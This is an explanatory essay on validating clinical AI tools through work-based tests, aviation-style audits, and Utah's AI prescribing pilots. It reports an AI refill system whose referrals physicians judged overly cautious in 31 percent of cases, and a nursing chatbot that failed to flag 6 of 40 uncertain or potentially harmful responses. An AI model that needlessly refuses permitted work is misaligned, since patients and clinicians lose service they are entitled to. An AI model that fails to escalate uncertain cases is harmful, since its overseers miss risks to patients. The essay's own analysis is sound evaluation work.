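Suppose five vendors offer systems that draft discharge plans. Before anyone uses them, the evaluator records each system's scores on the licensing exam and the work-based test. The hospital then assigns patients to systems at random, so no system gets the easier patients, and a physician reviews every draft before anyone acts on it. Later, other physicians count the severe failures in the original drafts without knowing the test scores or which system wrote each draft. The figures below are invented.

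| System | Exam score | Severe failures per 1,000 drafts, predicted by the work-based test | Severe failures per 1,000 drafts, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 94% | 9 | 8 |
| Q | 92% | 3 | 3 |
| R | 90% | 6 | 7 |
| S | 87% | 2 | 4 |
| T | 85% | 5 | 5 |

The work-based test ranks the five systems almost in order of their safety in use, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The exam's rank correlation is −0.3, and the system that scores highest on it is the most dangerous. A test that ranked the systems at random would reach 0.9 or better about 4 percent of the time, because 5 of the 120 possible orders are that close to the true one.

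Unlike the exam, the work-based test also predicts how many severe failures will occur in use, which the hospital can check with a single system. If System R makes 6 severe failures per 1,000 drafts in the test, 5,000 drafts on the ward should contain about 30, and usually between 19 and 41 allowing for chance. A count of 60 would show that the test was too easy or that its cases were unlike the ward's.

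The hospital can learn more by sorting the failures by kind of case. The work-based test might predict that System R will do badly when the ward has stopped a medicine and well on simple renewals. With 30 kinds of case, the hospital would have 30 predictions to check for each system and could compare them with the exam's scores by topic.

### The criterion problem

Industrial psychologists call the difficulty of measuring a criterion, such as injuries to patients, the "criterion problem." The hospital would face it in several forms.

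Few systems are available for any one job. If a study of eight systems found a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and safety in use, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.18 to 0.92. With 30 systems it would still run from 0.31 to 0.79, and many of the 30 would probably be versions of the same few models.

Severe failures are also rare. The hospital would need to review nearly 12,000 drafts from each of two systems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 2 and 4 severe failures per 1,000 drafts. At ten minutes a draft, that is almost 2,000 hours per system. Counting milder failures would be quicker, but the hospital would have to show that systems with a higher rate of mild failures also have a higher rate of severe ones.

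A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month would take a year to collect 12,000 drafts from one system, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. The results would still be evidence of whether the test predicts failures in use. If the test correctly predicted the failures of three successive versions, the hospital would have a reason to trust its prediction for the fourth.

When reviewers correct a failure, it doesn't show in the outcome. If a physician removes a dangerous dose from a draft plan, the patient is unharmed and the final plan looks fine, so the evaluator has to score the original draft as well as the approved plan. The physician's edits are an incomplete record of the draft's errors because they contain only the ones the physician noticed.

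Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers can give a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one finds 20 severe failures, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the failures the first found, so we might guess that the second found half of all failures, which makes the total 30. Together they found 25, so both missed about 5. This estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same failures, as they might with omissions.

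Finally, hospitals don't deploy systems that look unsafe, so a study of deployed systems includes only those with good scores. The absence of low scorers also weakened the correlations in the studies of physicians and soldiers. A hospital can study a weak AI system in a silent trial, in which the system writes drafts for current patients but the staff treating them never see the drafts. Reviewers can count its failures without putting anyone at risk. A silent trial can't show how physicians would respond to the drafts, so it would validate only a test of the model by itself.

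### Aviation's Advanced Qualification Program

Airlines have long used task analysis to plan pilots' training and then revised the training based on its results. Since 1990, the FAA has let airlines replace its standard training schedule with their own under the Advanced Qualification Program.

Under the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), an airline begins by listing what pilots do in each phase of flight on a particular type of aircraft. It breaks each task into smaller steps and sets a standard for performing it. Analysts then rate how critical the task is and whether pilots get enough practice at it on ordinary flights. Critical tasks that pilots seldom perform, such as handling an engine failure at take-off, get more frequent training and checks. A test blueprint based on frequency would give these tasks less weight.

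Pilots take the main check as a crew, flying a realistic trip in a simulator. The airline builds the events of the trip from its task analysis and from past incidents. Examiners also run a "first look", testing some manoeuvres before the pilots have had any refresher practice to see how far their skills have faded since the last session. The airline trains its examiners to grade consistently, sends results to the FAA without pilots' names, and changes the training where the results are poor. The cycle initially lasts 24 months, and the FAA can extend it to 36 if the airline justifies the extension.

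The hospital itself could test each new version of the model on unseen cases before the vendor can adjust it.

It is hard to show that AQP has prevented accidents. The airlines volunteered for it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Accidents are also too rare for a comparison of individual airlines. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and a fatal accident rate of one in 5 million flights would have about a 37 percent chance of going ten years without a fatal accident. If AQP halved the rate, the chance would rise to 61 percent, so ten years without a fatal accident would be weak evidence that the programme works.

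National figures combine the effects of AQP with those of other changes. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the FAA and the industry, reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. During those years airlines also installed better terrain warning systems, changed their procedures and retired older aircraft, so AQP's contribution to the decline could have been large or small.

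### Observers on ordinary flights

Simulator checks show what pilots can do when they know they are being graded. To learn what crews usually do, researchers at the University of Texas worked with airlines in the 1990s to develop the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the cockpit on a routine flight and records threats, errors and how the crew responds to them. A threat is something outside the crew's control that makes the flight harder, such as a storm or a confusing instruction from air traffic control.

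Crews can refuse to be observed, and the observer records no names. Afterwards, representatives of the airline and its pilots go through the records together and remove any "error" that did not break the airline's procedures. The airline picks a few problems to work on and repeats the audit some years later.

Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA) include uneventful flights, so they can be used to calculate an error rate, while confidential reports can't. Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect, who worked on the method, reported in 2006 that crews made at least one error on about 80 percent of observed flights. About a quarter of the errors led to another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. Since almost all of these flights ended safely, a simple count of errors is a poor measure of danger.

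The best-known evidence that LOSA improves safety comes from Continental Airlines, which ran an audit in 1996, trained its pilots to manage errors, and ran another audit in 2000. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual on LOSA, the second audit found 70 percent fewer approaches that failed the airline's criteria for a stable approach. Unstable approaches can lead to landing accidents. But the comparison had no control group, and other changes at the airline may have contributed. Crews may also fly more carefully when observed, though this would explain the improvement only if the effect had grown between the audits.

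The hospital could send trained observers to ordinary shifts. Its software can record that a physician approved a plan after 40 seconds, but an observer might see that the physician was answering a nurse's question for 30 of them. If observers watched 400 approvals and saw physicians skip the ward notes in 60, the hospital could compare that 15 percent with the rate in the joint test. A much lower rate in the test would mean that the test had made reviewers unusually careful.

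### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is running a live trial of AI prescribing in stages. Its agreement with Nolla Health allows an AI system to diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and gels from an approved list. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stricter conditions at the start and less frequent checks later.

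| Stage | October press account | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription, for up to 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily, covering 500 patients | Weekly review after the fact, once physicians agree with at least 95% of decisions and the AI has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases |
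| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10%, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The signed *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) binds Nolla to the safety protocol in its final proposal, and the parties can amend that protocol in writing.

If reviewers saw no serious error in the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the rate would be about 3 percent by the 3/*n* rule. After 500 clean cases, it would be about 0.6 percent. If reviewers noticed only half of the serious errors, these bounds would double to about 6 and 1.2 percent.

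The state's 95 percent threshold has the same weakness as an exam's pass mark, because it counts a disagreement about the strength of a cream the same as one that could injure the patient. The system would still qualify if physicians disagreed with 25 of its decisions in 500 cases. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show how serious the remaining disagreements were.

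The rule about hard stops addresses severe harm more directly. A hard stop is a condition that must block the prescription or send the case to a person, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. But how strong this evidence is depends on how many patients had such a condition. If only 20 of the 500 did, the system could have caught all 20 and still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent.

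Sampling gives much weaker protection than full review. If physicians check a random 10 percent of prescriptions, the sample will include, on average, one in every ten serious errors. Patients' complaints may reveal some of the other errors sooner. The state also requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. Autonomous prescribing is then suspended, and physicians again review every prescription.

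A proposed Utah law would exclude sampling and after-the-fact checks from its definition of "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The exclusion makes sense for protecting patients, because neither can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient it was written for. Both can still be used to measure how often the system fails.

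Utah could turn the pilot into a small validation study by having an outside group write a work-based acne test and predict how often physicians will find each kind of failure. But serious harm from these creams should be rare, so even an accurate prediction would be limited evidence about riskier work. The state says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This policy is sensible, but hospitals most need evidence about the riskiest uses, and those will be tested last.

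#### Results from the refill pilot

Utah has published five months of results from an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 percent of the time.

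The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also give the second physician some cases that the first had approved.

The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious. The state accepts this for now, writing in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more. After such a change, the 91 percent figure would describe the old system, and the additional approvals would be cases that the old system would have referred to a physician as too uncertain.

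Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", which is encouraging. These are still mostly judgments about the AI's decisions, and a validation study would also track what happens to the patients.

The state has since corrected a weakness in its rule for moving to the next phase. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 reviewed prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally, each would have had only 25 cases. Even if none of those 25 had contained a serious error, the group's serious error rate could still have been as high as about 11 percent. With 250 cases and no serious errors, the limit is about 1.2 percent.

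The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April. The board called for an immediate suspension and said it had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The state later set up a working group with the board. In a validation study, outside clinicians should help define a serious failure before the first patient enrols, because they will find it hard to trust a definition chosen by the company.

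### Live evidence from nursing

Studies of AI in live care are scarce in nursing too, and the two live evaluations in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* left important outcomes unmeasured.

In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,185 hospital outpatients to a reception service run by nurses alone or by nurses with an audio chatbot. Patients in the chatbot group were more satisfied, with an average rating of 3.91 against 3.39, and had to repeat their questions less often. Ratings of factual accuracy and safety did not differ significantly.

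The chatbot was supposed to alert a nurse when it was uncertain. Researchers later identified 40 responses that were uncertain or potentially harmful, and the chatbot had failed to flag 6 of them. With so few cases, the true share of missed responses could plausibly be between 7 and 29 percent. The study did not follow what happened to the patients or measure whether the nurses' total workload fell.

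The other report covers 1,606 automated phone calls that prepared patients for medical procedures. A registered nurse reviewed every call. In the second phase, 24 of 800 calls had a reliability problem. The researchers estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with 20 minutes without the system. However, the 20-minute figure was the nurses' own estimate, and no comparison group received ordinary care at the same time.

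Both reports evaluated a way of working, and neither shows whether an earlier test could have predicted the failures. A future trial could check this with fairly little extra work by giving the system an exam and a work-based test before the first patient arrives. The review also found no study of what happens to patients who need redress after an AI error.

A related trial shows why researchers have to measure the whole job. Patients used an AI system before seeing a specialist, and their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes instead of the usual 4.41. But they had spent an average of 3.51 minutes with the AI, and physicians also had to read its report. The trial did not measure the total time.

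### Cost and renewal

An evaluation goes out of date when the model or the job changes, but the hospital doesn't have to repeat all of it each time.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Test cases and joint test; search for new kinds of failure |
| New ward or group of patients | Task counts, severity ratings and sample of cases |
| New treatment guideline | Required results for the affected cases |
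| New screen or way of reviewing drafts | Hazard analysis, interviews with reviewers and joint test |

The recurring tests may take more time than the original study of the work. Grading 600 drafts at ten minutes each takes 100 hours, and the joint test takes another 90. If the vendor released a new version every three months, the hospital would spend 760 hours a year on these two tests. The expert interviews might take 600 hours, but they would average 120 hours a year if the hospital repeated them every five years, as Knapp and Knapp advise for a practice analysis. Automatic grading could reduce the 100 hours of grading, though physicians would have to keep checking the grader.

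A small hospital probably doesn't have the resources to run the full process for every AI tool it uses. It could reserve that process for tools that can cause severe harm and use a lighter check for the rest. For minor updates, it might rerun the fixed set of past failures and a few hundred ordinary cases, then repeat the joint test only if the drafts had changed noticeably. This shortcut could miss a rare new fault, so the hospital would still need to review a sample of drafts in use.

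Hospitals could also share the work. If ten hospitals used the same version and each had 1,000 discharges a month, they could collect 12,000 drafts in about five weeks, while one hospital would need a year. They would need to record which version wrote each draft. According to Nonalgorithmic, the proposed Utah law would require hospitals to state in writing which version of each AI tool they are running. Each hospital would also have to check that its patients and its review process resembled the others', because pooled results could hide a problem that occurred at only one hospital.
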